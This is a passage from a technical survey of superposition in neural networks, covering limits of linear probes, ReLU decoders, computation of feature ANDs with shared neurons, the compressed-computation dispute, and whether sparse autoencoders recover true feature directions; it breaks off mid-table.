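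Garg and colleagues also ask whether a bias and an activation function help. They consider features that are either 0 or 1 and require only that each probe's reading exceeds some threshold exactly when its feature is on. The lower bound on the width keeps the same order. An increasing activation function applied to each reading separately doesn't help either, because its outputs can separate "on" from "off" only if the readings already did.

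### A ReLU decoder on typical and worst-case inputs

This seems to clash with the earlier result from Ivanitskiy and colleagues that a ReLU decoder can identify on the order of $d/\ln n$ active features, nearly as many as basis pursuit. Their decoder computes $\text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$ on inputs $x$ with entries 0 or 1. It achieves *support recovery* if its output is positive for exactly the active features.

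Their result concerns random inputs, where each feature is active independently with probability $p$. They set each bias so that the cutoff lies halfway between the expected readings for "off" and "on". Errors then occur only if the interference on some feature strays more than $1/2$ from its average. For unit vectors that form a tight frame, the variance of the interference is at most $k/d$, where $k = pn$ is the expected number of active features. A tail bound and a union bound over all $n$ features give a success probability of at least $1 - \eta$ when

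$$k \le d\left(\frac{1}{8\ln(2n/\eta)} - \frac\mu6\right).$$

For the decoder to work on *every* input with at most $k$ active features, the bias for feature $i$ has to satisfy two demands. It must silence the feature when it is off and the $k$ features with the largest positive overlaps are on. It must also leave the feature positive when it is on together with the $k - 1$ features whose overlaps are most negative. A suitable bias exists exactly when

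$$\text{(sum of the } k \text{ largest positive overlaps)} + \text{(sum of the } k-1 \text{ largest negative overlaps, in size)} < \|w_i\|^2$$

for every feature, counting missing terms as zero. Unlike the null space property, this is easy to check for a given $W$. In the triangle both overlaps are $-1/2$. Two active features give $0 + 1/2$, which is below 1, but three give $0 + 1$, which isn't. In the regular pentagon, one active feature gives 0.31, and two give $0.62 + 0.81$, so the pentagon supports only one.

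For equiangular tight frames with more than $d + 1$ vectors, Ivanitskiy and colleagues solve the condition exactly. The largest $k$ that satisfies it is about $1/(2\mu)$, or order $\sqrt d$. One of their examples has 50 vectors in 25 dimensions with a coherence of $1/7$. The decoder is guaranteed to work there for up to three active features, but with a suitable bias it also identifies all six active features in one input they show.

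If $k$ can be at most of order $\sqrt d$, then $d$ must be at least of order $k^2$, which is the quadratic law of Garg and colleagues. The two papers agree because Garg and colleagues require success on every sparse input, including the one where all the interference points the same way, while Ivanitskiy and colleagues gain their extra capacity by allowing failure on a small fraction of inputs. The extra capacity does not come from the ReLU, since plain thresholds on linear readings would identify the same active features. The ReLU does improve the reconstructed values, as in the one-dimensional example, by setting the readings of inactive features to exactly zero.

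| Decoder | What it recovers | Inputs | Order of the width | $n = 10^6$, $k = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basis pursuit | exact values | every $k$-sparse input | $k \ln(n/k)$ | 216 |
| ReLU decoder | which features are on | most random inputs | $k \ln n$ | 276 |
| Linear probes, with or without bias and activation | values within $\varepsilon$, or which features are on | every $k$-sparse input | between $\frac{k^2}{\ln k}\ln\frac nk$ and $k^2 \ln n$ | between 1,445 and 5,526 |

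The last column omits all constants, so it compares growth rates and doesn't give usable widths. With its constant included, the random construction of Garg and colleagues would need about 88,000 dimensions to keep errors below one half. Constants can also hide the gap between typical and worst-case inputs. For a tight frame of 65,536 directions in 4,096 dimensions with a coherence of $1/64$, the theorem for random inputs allows about 20 active features at 99% reliability, while the coherence argument covers every input with up to 32. The theorem gives the higher limit only in larger layers. With sixteen times as many dimensions and features, and a coherence of $1/256$, it allows about 385 active features, compared with 128 for the coherence argument.

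Barin-Pacela and colleagues make a similar comparison for a million features with 100 active. They get about 920 dimensions for nonlinear recovery and 20,000 for linear recovery, and note that a typical width of 4,096 lies between them. This is suggestive, but the 20,000 figure omits the lower bound's unknown constant. At a tolerance of one half, the condition $n > 5k^3/\varepsilon^2$ would also require more than 20 million features, not one million.

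### Linear probes and SAE encoders

A ReLU sparse autoencoder reads each latent with a linear map, a bias and a ReLU, so the worst-case limit for linear probes applies to its encoder too. (Some SAEs instead keep only the $k$ largest readings. That compares latents with each other, and the result on activation functions doesn't directly cover it.)

One can see what the encoder lacks by comparing it with iterative thresholding, a standard way to do sparse coding. Starting from $f = 0$, this method repeats the step

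$$f \leftarrow \text{ReLU}\big(f + \tau W^\top(h - Wf) - \lambda\big),$$

where $\tau$ is a step size, $\lambda$ is a small penalty that favours sparse answers, and the ReLU assumes that feature values can't be negative. The first step gives $\text{ReLU}(\tau W^\top h - \lambda)$, which has exactly the form of an SAE encoder. Each later step subtracts what the current estimate already explains before reading the features again. An SAE encoder stops after one step.

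Adding a third feature with direction $(0, 1)$ to the cat direction $(1, 0)$ and the happy direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ from the opening example gives three features in two dimensions, so no choice of probes removes all the interference. A text with cat value 2 and no other features has readings of 2, 1.2 and 0 along the three directions. A bias of $-1.2$ would set the happy latent to zero here, but a text with cat value 4 would need a bias of $-2.4$, and either bias would also zero the happy latent on a text that is only happy, with value 1. Matching pursuit avoids this problem. On the cat texts, it picks the cat direction and subtracts that component, which leaves a remainder of zero.

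Trained encoders can partly make up for this by learning which features tend to occur together, but that fails when the combinations change. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this on artificial data by holding back certain combinations of active features during training. If feature 1 always appears with feature 2 in training but with feature 3 in the test, a linear probe for feature 1 can score well in training by partly detecting feature 2. On the held-out combinations, linear probes correctly identified whether a feature was above one half about 83% of the time in the smaller cases. Iterative thresholding with the true $W$ reached about 97% at every size from 50 to 10,000 features. SAE latents had no consistent advantage over probing the activations directly.

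A good probe score therefore holds for the mixture of inputs it was measured on, and anyone who uses a probe as a monitor should test it on combinations of features that were rare or absent in training. The limits on linear reading apply to all $n$ features at once. A particular important feature may still have nearly a whole dimension to itself, and then a probe for it can be reliable on any input.

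The 97% depended on knowing $W$, and nobody knows $W$ for a language model. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran iterative thresholding with the directions an SAE had learned, it did barely better than the SAE's own encoder, because many of those directions were wrong.

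## Computing with features that share neurons

A network's layers also have to produce new features from old ones, such as "happy text about cats" from *cat* and *happy*. If both features are either 0 or 1, the new one is their logical AND. No linear map can compute it, but one neuron can:

$$\text{ReLU}(f_1 + f_2 - 1).$$

The AND of two features is 1 when both are on and 0 otherwise. 1,000 features form 499,500 pairs, so a layer that gives each pair its own neuron needs that many neurons. *Computation in superposition* means computing more nonlinear functions than there are neurons, so each neuron helps compute many of them.

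### Storage is the cheap part

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, study how wide a vector must be to compute ANDs of the features stored in it, without limiting the number of neurons. They store $n$ features along random directions and give every AND its own neuron, which adds the readings of its two features and compares the sum with a cutoff. Without interference the sum is 0, 1 or 2, so the obvious cutoff is 1.5.

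For a million features with 20 active, their first-order formula gives about 4,700 dimensions for every AND to be correct with high probability. Raising the cutoff to about 1.6 lowers this to about 3,200. The higher cutoff helps because about 20 million pairs have one active feature and only 190 have two, so the largest errors tend to come from pairs that should read "off". If the *expected number* of errors has to approach zero, the two widths rise to about 5,400 and 3,400. Pairs share readings, so one unusually high reading can make many ANDs fail together, and these rare cases raise the average number of errors.

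So a vector a few thousand numbers wide is enough, and for a fixed number of active features the required width grows only with $\ln n$. The main problem is the number of neurons that take this vector as input, which is 500 billion.

### All pairwise ANDs with shared neurons

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, reduce the number of neurons with a random construction:

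1. Connect each neuron to each input feature with probability $p$, always with weight 1.
2. Give every neuron a bias of $-1$, so that it fires only if at least two of its inputs are active.
3. To read the AND of two features, average the outputs of all the neurons connected to both.

Suppose four neurons connect to both A and B, and each has one more input, which is C, D, E and F respectively.

| Active features | Outputs of the four neurons | Average | Correct value of "A and B" |
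|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C, D | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, C | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| A, B, C | 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1.25 | 1 |
| A, C, D, E | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

When A and C are active, the first neuron fires, which is correct for the pair A and C but wrong for A and B. The other three neurons do not fire, so the average is only 0.25 and a cutoff of 0.5 still gives the correct answer. In the last row, so many other features are active that the answer is wrong.

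In general, each other active feature connects to a fraction $p$ of the neurons that read a given pair. With $k$ active features, the expected reading is therefore $(k-1)p$ if one member of the pair is on, $1 + (k-2)p$ if both are, and about $k(k-1)p^2/2$ if neither is. Sparsity keeps the unwanted terms small, and averaging over many neurons keeps the reading close to its expected value. With 10,000 neurons, $p = 0.1$ and three active features, about 100 neurons read each pair, and the three expected readings are 0.2, 1.1 and 0.03. For 1,000 features, a cutoff at one half then gets all 499,500 ANDs right on more than 99.9% of random inputs. This takes a fiftieth of the neurons that the one-per-pair solution needs.

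Hänni and colleagues prove a stricter result, which covers *every* input with at most $k$ active features, for fixed $k$. They set $p = \log^2 n/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the width, or number of neurons. About $\log^4 n$ neurons then read each pair at any width, while the fraction of those neurons that a third feature can disturb shrinks as $1/\sqrt d$. An error of at most $\varepsilon$ requires a width of order $\log^8 n/\varepsilon^2$. This grows very slowly with $n$, but Shi and colleagues point out that $\log_2^8 n$ is about 25 billion for a million features. The theorem describes how the required width grows and doesn't give a practical estimate of it.

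So far, the neurons have read the features directly. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, each neuron must first read its features from a compressed vector, and it picks up interference from every feature it connects to, whether or not that feature is active. The required width then rises to order $\sqrt n/\varepsilon^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

Errors also build up from layer to layer, so Hänni and colleagues require linear accessibility, meaning that each reading must be within $\varepsilon$ of the true value. A cutoff that separates "on" from "off" isn't enough, because the gap can be so narrow that no MLP layer makes the AND of two such features separable. Their deep networks alternate AND layers with layers that reduce the errors in the readings. This lets a network of width $d$ imitate a sparse logical circuit with about $d^{1.5}$ features per layer, on all but a negligible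 fraction of sparse inputs. Slightly changing an activation vector in GPT-2 small barely affects the output, which they regard as weak evidence that trained networks correct errors too.

### Counting the possible tasks

In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) use a counting argument to prove a limit on computation. They consider a single architecture that must be able to perform every task in a large family by changing only its weights. In one family, each task is to output the ANDs of an ordered list of $n'$ pairs. In another, each task is to apply a particular permutation to the features.

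If the network never makes mistakes, two different tasks need different weights, because they disagree on some input. With $B$ bits of weights there are only $2^B$ settings, so $B$ must be at least the base-2 logarithm of the number of tasks. A million features have $(10^6)!$ permutations, so a network that can be set to compute any of them needs about 18.5 million bits of weights. Identifying one active feature out of a million takes only 20 bits. Storage takes far fewer bits than computation because an activation vector only has to identify the features that are on, while the weights have to specify what happens to every feature.

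The limit on bits becomes a limit on width once the depth and the precision of the weights are fixed. A single $d \times d$ matrix with 8 bits per weight needs a width of at least 1,520 to hold 18.5 million bits. In general, $n'$ outputs require on the order of $n'\log n'$ bits and a width of order

$$\sqrt{n' \log n'},$$

whereas representing the same outputs takes a width of order $\log n'$.

Allowing some mistakes doesn't help much. Suppose the network may be wrong on a fraction $\varepsilon < 1/2$ of a set of test inputs. If one setting of the weights worked for two tasks, those tasks could differ on at most a fraction $2\varepsilon$ of the inputs. Adler and Shavit find a large subfamily in which any two tasks differ on more than that, much as codewords in an error-correcting code differ in many positions, so each task still needs its own weights.

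They also construct networks that come close to the limit, with a width of order $\sqrt{n'}\log n'$ and a constant number of layers. These networks are exact when at most two inputs are active, and the resources they need grow exponentially with the number of active inputs. If an AND's inputs appear in few other ANDs, the construction assigns a random set of neurons to that AND's output and routes both inputs there. Hänni and colleagues instead assign a random set of neurons to each *input* and compute each AND with the neurons its two inputs share.

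Under these assumptions, a layer of width $d$ can compute at most about $d^2/\log d$ features, even though it could store exponentially many. Adler and Shavit conclude that the number of parameters is a good estimate of how many features a network computes. This applies to networks that must be able to perform any task in the family. A single task can need far fewer parameters. For example, the permutation that leaves every feature in place requires no computation.

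This also explains why the two papers' widths don't conflict. All pairs of $n$ features make about $n^2/2$ outputs, so Adler and Shavit's limit would require a width of order $n\sqrt{\log n}$, while Hänni and colleagues need only about $\sqrt n$. Computing all pairs is one fixed task, so the weights don't have to encode a choice among many. Someone chooses a particular pair only afterwards, by picking a readout vector for it, and those vectors don't count toward the layer's width. Shi and colleagues add that the difference isn't due to approximate readouts, since any reading with an error below one half becomes exact after rounding.

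| What the network must do | Order of the width, for fixed $k$ |
|---|---|
| Represent $n'$ features | $\log n'$ |
| Compute all pairs of $n$ separate inputs | $\log^8 n/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Compute all pairs of $n$ inputs in superposition | $\sqrt n/\varepsilon^2$, times logarithmic factors |
| Imitate a deep circuit with $n$ features per layer | $n^{2/3}$, times logarithmic factors |
| Be able to compute any ordered list of $n'$ pairs | between $\sqrt{n'\log n'}$ and $\sqrt{n'}\log n'$ |

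### The compressed-computation dispute

These constructions show that suitable weights exist, but training might not find them. Three papers, all co-authored by Stefan Heimersheim, tested this on one small task and reached different conclusions.

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) tested a method that splits trained weights into components. As a test case, they trained 50 ReLU neurons to compute $x_i + \text{ReLU}(x_i)$ for 100 sparse features with values between $-1$ and 1. A fixed random matrix $E$ placed the features in a residual stream of width 1,000, and a residual connection carried the input past the neurons to the output.

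The obvious solution computes 50 of the ReLUs perfectly and ignores the rest. The average of $\text{ReLU}(x)^2$ between $-1$ and 1 is $1/6$, so ignoring half the features gives a mean squared error per active feature of $1/12$, or 0.083. The trained network reached about 0.06 and used its 50 neurons for all 100 features, so it seemed to be computing more functions than it had neurons. Braun and colleagues suspected that the solution depended less on sparsity than computation in superposition should, so they called it "compressed computation" instead.

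Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the residual connection. The 100 random directions overlap slightly, so this connection returns $E^\top E x$ instead of $x$. To compensate, the neurons have to output

$$\text{ReLU}(x) + Mx, \qquad M = I - E^\top E .$$

The extra term $Mx$ is a linear mixture of the other features. With $M$ set to zero, the network no longer achieved a loss below 0.083 on sparse inputs. A network trained with the mixing term lost its advantage as soon as training continued without it, so the term did more than help training find a better solution. With random mixing matrices, the loss fell as the typical size of the entries grew to about 0.03, then rose. The neurons read from and wrote to mostly the 50 directions that the mixing matrix amplified most.

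This is convincing evidence that the low loss came from the mixing term, although the details remain unclear. Bhagat and colleagues built weights by hand from a factorisation of $M$. These weights beat the obvious solution over a range of mixing strengths but didn't match the trained network.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the residual connection and changed the loss. With squared error, training again found the obvious solution. With the fourth power of the error, the model learned all 100 features about equally well. The exponent changes which solution has the lower loss. For two outputs, errors of 1 and 0 have a squared total of 1, while errors of 0.8 and 0.8 have a total of 1.28, so squared error favours getting one output right and ignoring the other. With fourth powers, the totals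 are 1 and 0.82, so the loss favours splitting the error evenly.

The standard deviation of the error across features, divided by the mean error, measures how unevenly the error is spread. For squared error, this ratio was 0.999. It would be 1 if half the features had no error and the other half shared it equally. For five exponents from 2.5 to 8, the ratio was between 0.028 and 0.046.

The fourth-power network uses a sparse code, in which five to seven neurons respond strongly to each feature and each neuron responds strongly to 10, 11 or 12 features. The weights from a feature to its strongly responding neurons average 0.34, and those to the other neurons average $-0.02$. The output matrix is nearly a scaled copy of the input matrix's pseudoinverse, which is the closest available substitute for an inverse. The cosine between the output matrix and the pseudoinverse is 0.996. When Ferreira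 da Silva and Heimersheim moved one feature's activation values onto the neurons of another feature with the same number of strongly responding neurons, the strongest output switched to the second feature in every case.

They then rebuilt the network from its code and three numbers: one weight for a feature's own neurons, one for all other neurons, and a scale for the output.

| Network | Fourth-power loss relative to the trained network |
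|---|---|
| Three numbers, learned code | 1.13 |
| Three numbers, best hand-designed code | 1.12 |
| 50 features with a neuron each, constant output for the rest | 26 |
| 50 features with a neuron each, rest ignored | 28 |
| Random weights | 56 |

So the exact assignment of neurons to features hardly matters, as long as the overlaps are small. Random codes not adjusted to reduce overlaps had 1.9 times the trained network's loss. The network also shrinks its outputs, with an average slope of about 0.81 instead of 1, which limits how much an active feature leaks into the outputs of inactive ones.

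This is much better evidence for computation in superposition than a low loss alone, because it identifies a mechanism and confirms it with an intervention. It also fits Borobia and colleagues' comparison, where fourth-power loss kept features linearly readable and squared error did not. But the task is a single layer of separate ReLUs, and language models train on neither loss. Squared error was enough to produce superposition in toy models that only store features, so results about storage may not apply to computation.

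### What training finds and what later layers use

Training doesn't always produce a sparse code. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained 1,000 neurons to compute the ANDs of all pairs of 100 inputs, with three active at a time. Each neuron gave every input one of two weights, typically about 0.1 or $-0.25$, in no visible pattern. Every neuron therefore contributed to every AND. By contrast, Adler and Shavit report that later work found their output-based routing in small trained networks.

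The readout in Newgas's network adds the neurons whose weights for the two inputs have the same sign and subtracts the others. Four neurons with weights of $\pm 1$ and no bias show how this works:

| Weights for A and B | Output if only A is on | Output if only B is on | Output if both are on |
|---|---|---|---|
| $+1, +1$ | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| $+1, -1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $-1, +1$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $-1, -1$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
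| First plus last, minus the middle two | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Half of the bottom row is exactly the AND. These weights need no training, since a random layer contains many neurons of all four kinds. Hänni and colleagues prove that this readout works for a randomly initialised MLP with Gaussian weights, and that its error shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt d$ when few inputs are active. In some of Newgas's runs with 10 or more active inputs, training left the first layer's weights at their initial values, and the network relied entirely on the readout.

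A probe that finds the AND of two features in a trained model is therefore weak evidence that the model learned to compute it, and weaker evidence that later layers use it. The same applies to "exactly one of the two is on", which equals $f_1 + f_2 - 2f_1f_2$, so a probe can read it whenever probes can read both features and their AND. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this could explain Marks's finding that probes can read such combinations of arbitrary features in language models. They urge similar caution about features that SAEs find. Running the same probe on a randomly initialised copy of the model would show how much of the probe's success does not depend on the model's training. Showing that the model uses the feature requires changing it in the activations and checking that the later computation changes accordingly.

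## Dictionary learning and whether sparse autoencoders find the true directions

Someone who sets out to interpret a layer of a language model has a large collection of activation vectors and nothing else. The feature directions and the feature values are both unknown, and both have to come from the same data:

$$h_i \approx W f_i \quad (i = 1, \ldots, N), \qquad \text{each } f_i \text{ sparse}.$$

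This problem is *dictionary learning*, and $W$ is the dictionary. Swapping two columns of $W$ along with their feature values leaves the reconstructed data unchanged, and so does doubling a column while halving its feature's values. A "unique" dictionary is therefore unique only up to the order and scale of its columns.

### From image patches to sparse autoencoders

In 1996 the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field learned a dictionary for small patches of nature photographs. Its columns were short, oriented edges, much like the patterns that simple cells in the mammalian visual cortex respond to. Other algorithms and photographs gave similar edges. According to *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016), this suggested that the features belong to the images and not to the algorithm. Interpretability researchers hope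 that the features SAEs find likewise belong to the model's activations and not to the SAE's training algorithm.

Many classical algorithms alternate between solving for the feature values $f_i$ and solving for $W$. With $W$ fixed, finding each $f_i$ is a compressed-sensing problem, and with the feature values fixed, finding $W$ is a least-squares fit. K-SVD, which Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein published in 2006, finds the feature values with a method such as matching pursuit, then updates the columns of $W$ one at a time. For column $j$, it takes the inputs that use this column, subtracts the other columns' contributions, and computes the SVD of the remainder. The leading singular vectors give the new column and its new feature values.

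Solving a separate sparse problem for every activation vector is expensive when there are hundreds of millions of them. An SAE replaces the solver with a single formula and trains it together with the dictionary:

$$z = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

The original version minimises the average of

$$\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j| ,$$

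where the second term is the *L1 penalty*. The decoder's columns need a fixed length, or else training could evade the penalty by shrinking $z$ and lengthening the columns. The penalty also makes active latents too small. If a single latent with a unit direction should have the value 1, the loss is lowest at $1 - \lambda/2$.

A *TopK* SAE avoids this by dropping the penalty. It keeps the $k$ largest entries of $z$, sets the others to zero, and minimises $\|h - \hat h\|^2$, often with an extra term that revives latents that never fire. The BatchTopK variant picks the largest entries across a whole batch, so the number of active latents can vary between inputs. JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each latent. Matryoshka SAEs are also trained to reconstruct the activation from only the first few latents, which pushes general features into those latents.

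All of these encoders compute every latent in one pass, without subtracting what the active latents already explain. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a test of how much accuracy this loses. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generated artificial activations of width 768 from 16,384 known features, many of them arranged in hierarchies, and trained SAEs with 4,096 latents. The best SAE's latents detected their best-matching features with an average F1 score of about 0.88 (a score of 1 means no misses and no false alarms). Supervised probes for the 4,096 most frequent features reached 0.974. Each probe compares a weighted sum with a cutoff, just as an SAE encoder does for each latent, so the one-pass form can't account for most of the gap between the SAE's score and a perfect one.

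Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also trained SAEs that choose their latents one at a time by matching pursuit. These rebuilt the activations better than any other type but were poor at finding features. When the features were packed into fewer dimensions, reconstruction improved further while the latents got worse. The encoder's extra flexibility seems to have let it fit the overlaps between directions.

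### When the data determine the dictionary

If only one feature is active at a time, the dictionary is unique up to the order and scale of its columns, and one example of each feature is enough to determine it. Each activation vector is a multiple of one column of $W$. Suppose a second dictionary of the same size can also represent every vector with one active entry. Then each $w_i$ is a multiple of some column of the second dictionary. Two features can't share a column, because their directions would be parallel. Since there are $n$ features and $n$ columns, each column of the second dictionary is a multiple of a different $w_i$.

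Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved the same for $k$ active features. They require that no two $k$-sparse lists give the same activation vector, which is a standard condition in compressed sensing. For $k = 2$, consider many inputs on which exactly features 1 and 2 are active. The rival dictionary has a finite number of column pairs, so with enough inputs one pair must reconstruct at least two linearly independent activation vectors, and so span the plane of $w_1$ and $w_2$. Another pair spans the plane of $w_1$ and $w_3$ by the same argument. The two planes meet only along $w_1$, and a combinatorial lemma shows that the rival dictionary must contain that direction as a column.

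The data must also contain many different combinations of active features. If every possible set of $k$ active features occurs in $k + 1$ randomly drawn inputs, the dictionary is unique with probability 1. For 65,536 features with 20 active, this condition requires about $2 \times 10^{79}$ inputs. Garfinkle and Hillar showed that $n$ well-chosen sets are enough, such as the sets of $k$ consecutive features when the features are arranged in a ring. However, their proof then needs an enormous number of examples of each set. They also proved that small noise in the data causes only a proportionally small error in the directions.

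The theorem also covers dictionaries with more columns than there are features, but it guarantees fewer true directions as the dictionary grows. With 1,000 features in a ring and 10 active, each extra column can lower the guaranteed number by up to nine. A dictionary of 1,050 columns therefore contains at least 550 true directions, and at 1,112 columns the theorem no longer guarantees any.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and learning may well succeed with much less data. The assumption that the learner uses exact codes with the correct $k$ is more worrying for SAEs.

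### Sparsity that is too loose or too tight

Suppose two features have directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ and are never active together, and an SAE has three latents that point along $(0.71, 0.71)$, $(0.71, -0.71)$ and $(-0.71, 0.71)$. With activations of 0.71 each, the first two latents reconstruct $(1, 0)$ exactly, and the first and third reconstruct $(0, 1)$. The reconstruction error is zero, but every latent is at least 45 degrees from both true directions.

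Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) show in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* that whenever an SAE has more latents than there are features, many solutions give exact reconstruction, and some of them contain no true feature. Their analysis leaves out the sparsity penalty, which would rule out the example above because the rotated latents need two active entries with a sum of 1.41, while the true directions need one entry of 1. A TopK SAE with $k = 1$ can reach zero error only with the true directions, but with $k = 2$ it could learn the rotated ones.

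Too much pressure towards sparsity gives a different wrong answer. Let "about animals" have the direction $(1, 0)$ and "about cats" the direction $(0, 1)$. Every text about cats is also about animals, so its activation vector is $(1, 1)$. Two dictionaries rebuild all the texts exactly:

| | True dictionary: $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ | Merged dictionary: $(1, 0)$ and $(0.71, 0.71)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Other animal text, $(1, 0)$ | values 1 and 0 | values 1 and 0 |
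| Cat text, $(1, 1)$ | values 1 and 1 | values 0 and 1.41 |
| L1 penalty for one text of each kind | $3\lambda$ | $2.41\lambda$ |
| Most latents active at once | 2 | 1 |

The L1 penalty favours the merged dictionary, and a TopK SAE with $k = 1$ needs it to reconstruct texts about cats. Someone who inspects the first latent would see it fire on texts about dogs and horses and label it "animals", but it doesn't fire on texts about cats. This is called *feature absorption*, because the cat latent has absorbed part of the animal feature.

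In that example both features always have the value 1. Suppose instead that a cat text has animal value $s$ and cat value $t$. The merged dictionary then needs the values $s - t$ and $1.41t$, so it can't exactly reconstruct texts where $t$ is larger than $s$. When $s$ is larger, the merged dictionary still has a lower L1 penalty, but it no longer helps a TopK SAE with $k = 2$, since both dictionaries use two latents. Whether absorption lowers the training loss therefore depends on how the two values vary together.

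When a parent feature has two children, an SAE may have no latent for the parent. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives the example of a family made up of "pet", "dog" and "cat". If the SAE has one latent available for the family, it learns roughly the pet direction, and the latent fires on every member. With two latents, the best choice is one for "pet plus dog" and one for "pet plus cat", so no latent fires on all pets, which is called *feature splitting*. With three latents, the SAE can represent the parent and both children, provided that $k$ is large enough.

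This sequence appeared in SAEs of different sizes for the prefix "a" and its two-letter continuations. With 512 latents, the "a" latent fired on 96% of the "ab" examples. With 2,048 latents, it fired on only 24% of them, while a separate "ab" latent fired on 87%. With 131,072 latents, the "a" latent was back up to 95%, and an "ab" latent fired on 75%. Raising $k$ in the smaller SAEs to the level of the largest removed the dip. This suggests that the main cause of splitting here was too small a $k$ rather than too few latents.

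### What training can guarantee

In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derive an optimal solution for a simplified SAE that has no bias or L1 penalty and uses the transpose of its encoder as its decoder. They find that the true directions are optimal if they form antipodal pairs or polygons and there are at least $n$ latents. The feature values can still be wrong when both features of an antipodal pair are active. Cui and colleagues count this as a failure of SAEs, but the activation vector contains only the difference between the two values, so no decoder could recover them.

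The optimality result also seems too broad. Four latents along the positive and negative axes reconstruct every point of a plane exactly, and the three directions of a triangle don't, so the triangle can't be optimal once a fourth latent is available. The paper's other result is safer. If features are so rare that at most one is active at a time, and no two directions have a positive overlap, an SAE with exactly $n$ latents has the true directions as its only optimum. SAEs for language models typically have dozens of latents active at once, which is far from the one-at-a-time condition.

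Training may also miss an optimum that exists. In an example from Tang and colleagues, two features have the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. One latent fires on both and reconstructs each as $(0.5, 0.5)$, while the other never fires. Changing only the decoder doesn't lower the error, and neither does changing only the encoder if the same features still activate the same latents. The dead latent gets no gradient that would reactivate it. Tang and colleagues prove that such traps exist for every way an encoder can divide the features among latents, as long as some latent gets more than one. This includes absorption, where, for instance, one latent represents border collies and another represents the remaining dogs. Resetting dead latents during training led to a lower final loss on Llama 3.1 8B.

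Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, modify the training algorithm and prove that it recovers every feature when the data come from their statistical model, in which each activation is a sparse sum of feature directions with nonnegative weights. The algorithm adjusts each latent's bias during training so that the latent keeps firing, but only rarely. For language models they use a variant that sorts latents into groups with different target frequencies. On models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, this variant matched the best methods at trading off sparsity against error and learned more consistent features than TopK across random seeds. This is the strongest positive result about an SAE training algorithm, but it does not show whether a language model's activations follow the statistical model.

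Artificial data show how far the standard algorithms are from such a guarantee. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, placed 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct number of latents and the correct average sparsity:

| Type of SAE | Features recovered, all equally common | Features recovered, very unequal frequencies |
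|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | almost none | 7 to 9% |

In the first setting, the three unsuccessful types explained about 67% of the variance, although BatchTopK reached a cosine similarity of 0.8 with only 3 true directions. In the second, every type explained about 71% and found mainly the most frequent features. The task is hard because, by the rule of thumb $2k\ln(n/k)$, reading 20 active features out of 3,200 takes about 200 dimensions even with the right dictionary. But TopK's success shows that the data were enough to determine the directions.

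The ranking doesn't hold in every setting. On a benchmark by Tang and colleagues with 1,000 features in 768 dimensions, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs recovered about 84% of the features, almost the same as TopK, while ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs recovered none at a cosine similarity threshold of 0.95. The comparison used the encoder's vectors, which needn't equal the feature directions even in a perfect SAE. In both benchmarks, a researcher who looked only at explained variance could easily have trusted the wrong dictionary.

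### Random seeds and random directions

No list of true features exists for a language model, so the evidence there is less direct. Paulo and Belrose (2025) retrained the same SAE from a different random start and found that the features could differ substantially. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) ran the same check in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, using 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each on layer 7 of GPT-2. They counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. Many reappeared in nearly all of them, a smaller group in almost none, and few fell in between.

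Unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and tended to respond to word fragments, punctuation and capital letters. Removing unstable latents hurt the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one to make up for their lower firing rate.

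The unstable latents also have some structure. Together they occupy a smaller part of the space than the stable ones, and nearly the same part in every run. We would expect this if the runs had found different axes for a shared subspace, like the rotated latents in the two-feature example. A curved feature that latents can tile in many ways could produce a similar pattern. Gerasimov and colleagues also built a more stable SAE by pooling the latents of several runs and keeping those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE.

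In a harsher check, Korznikov and colleagues tested whether the usual evaluations can distinguish a learned dictionary from a random one. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, keeping each decoder direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point while letting the encoder learn freely.

| Evaluation | Fully trained | Directions kept near their random start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
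| Accuracy of predicting when a latent fires from its description | 0.90 | 0.87 |
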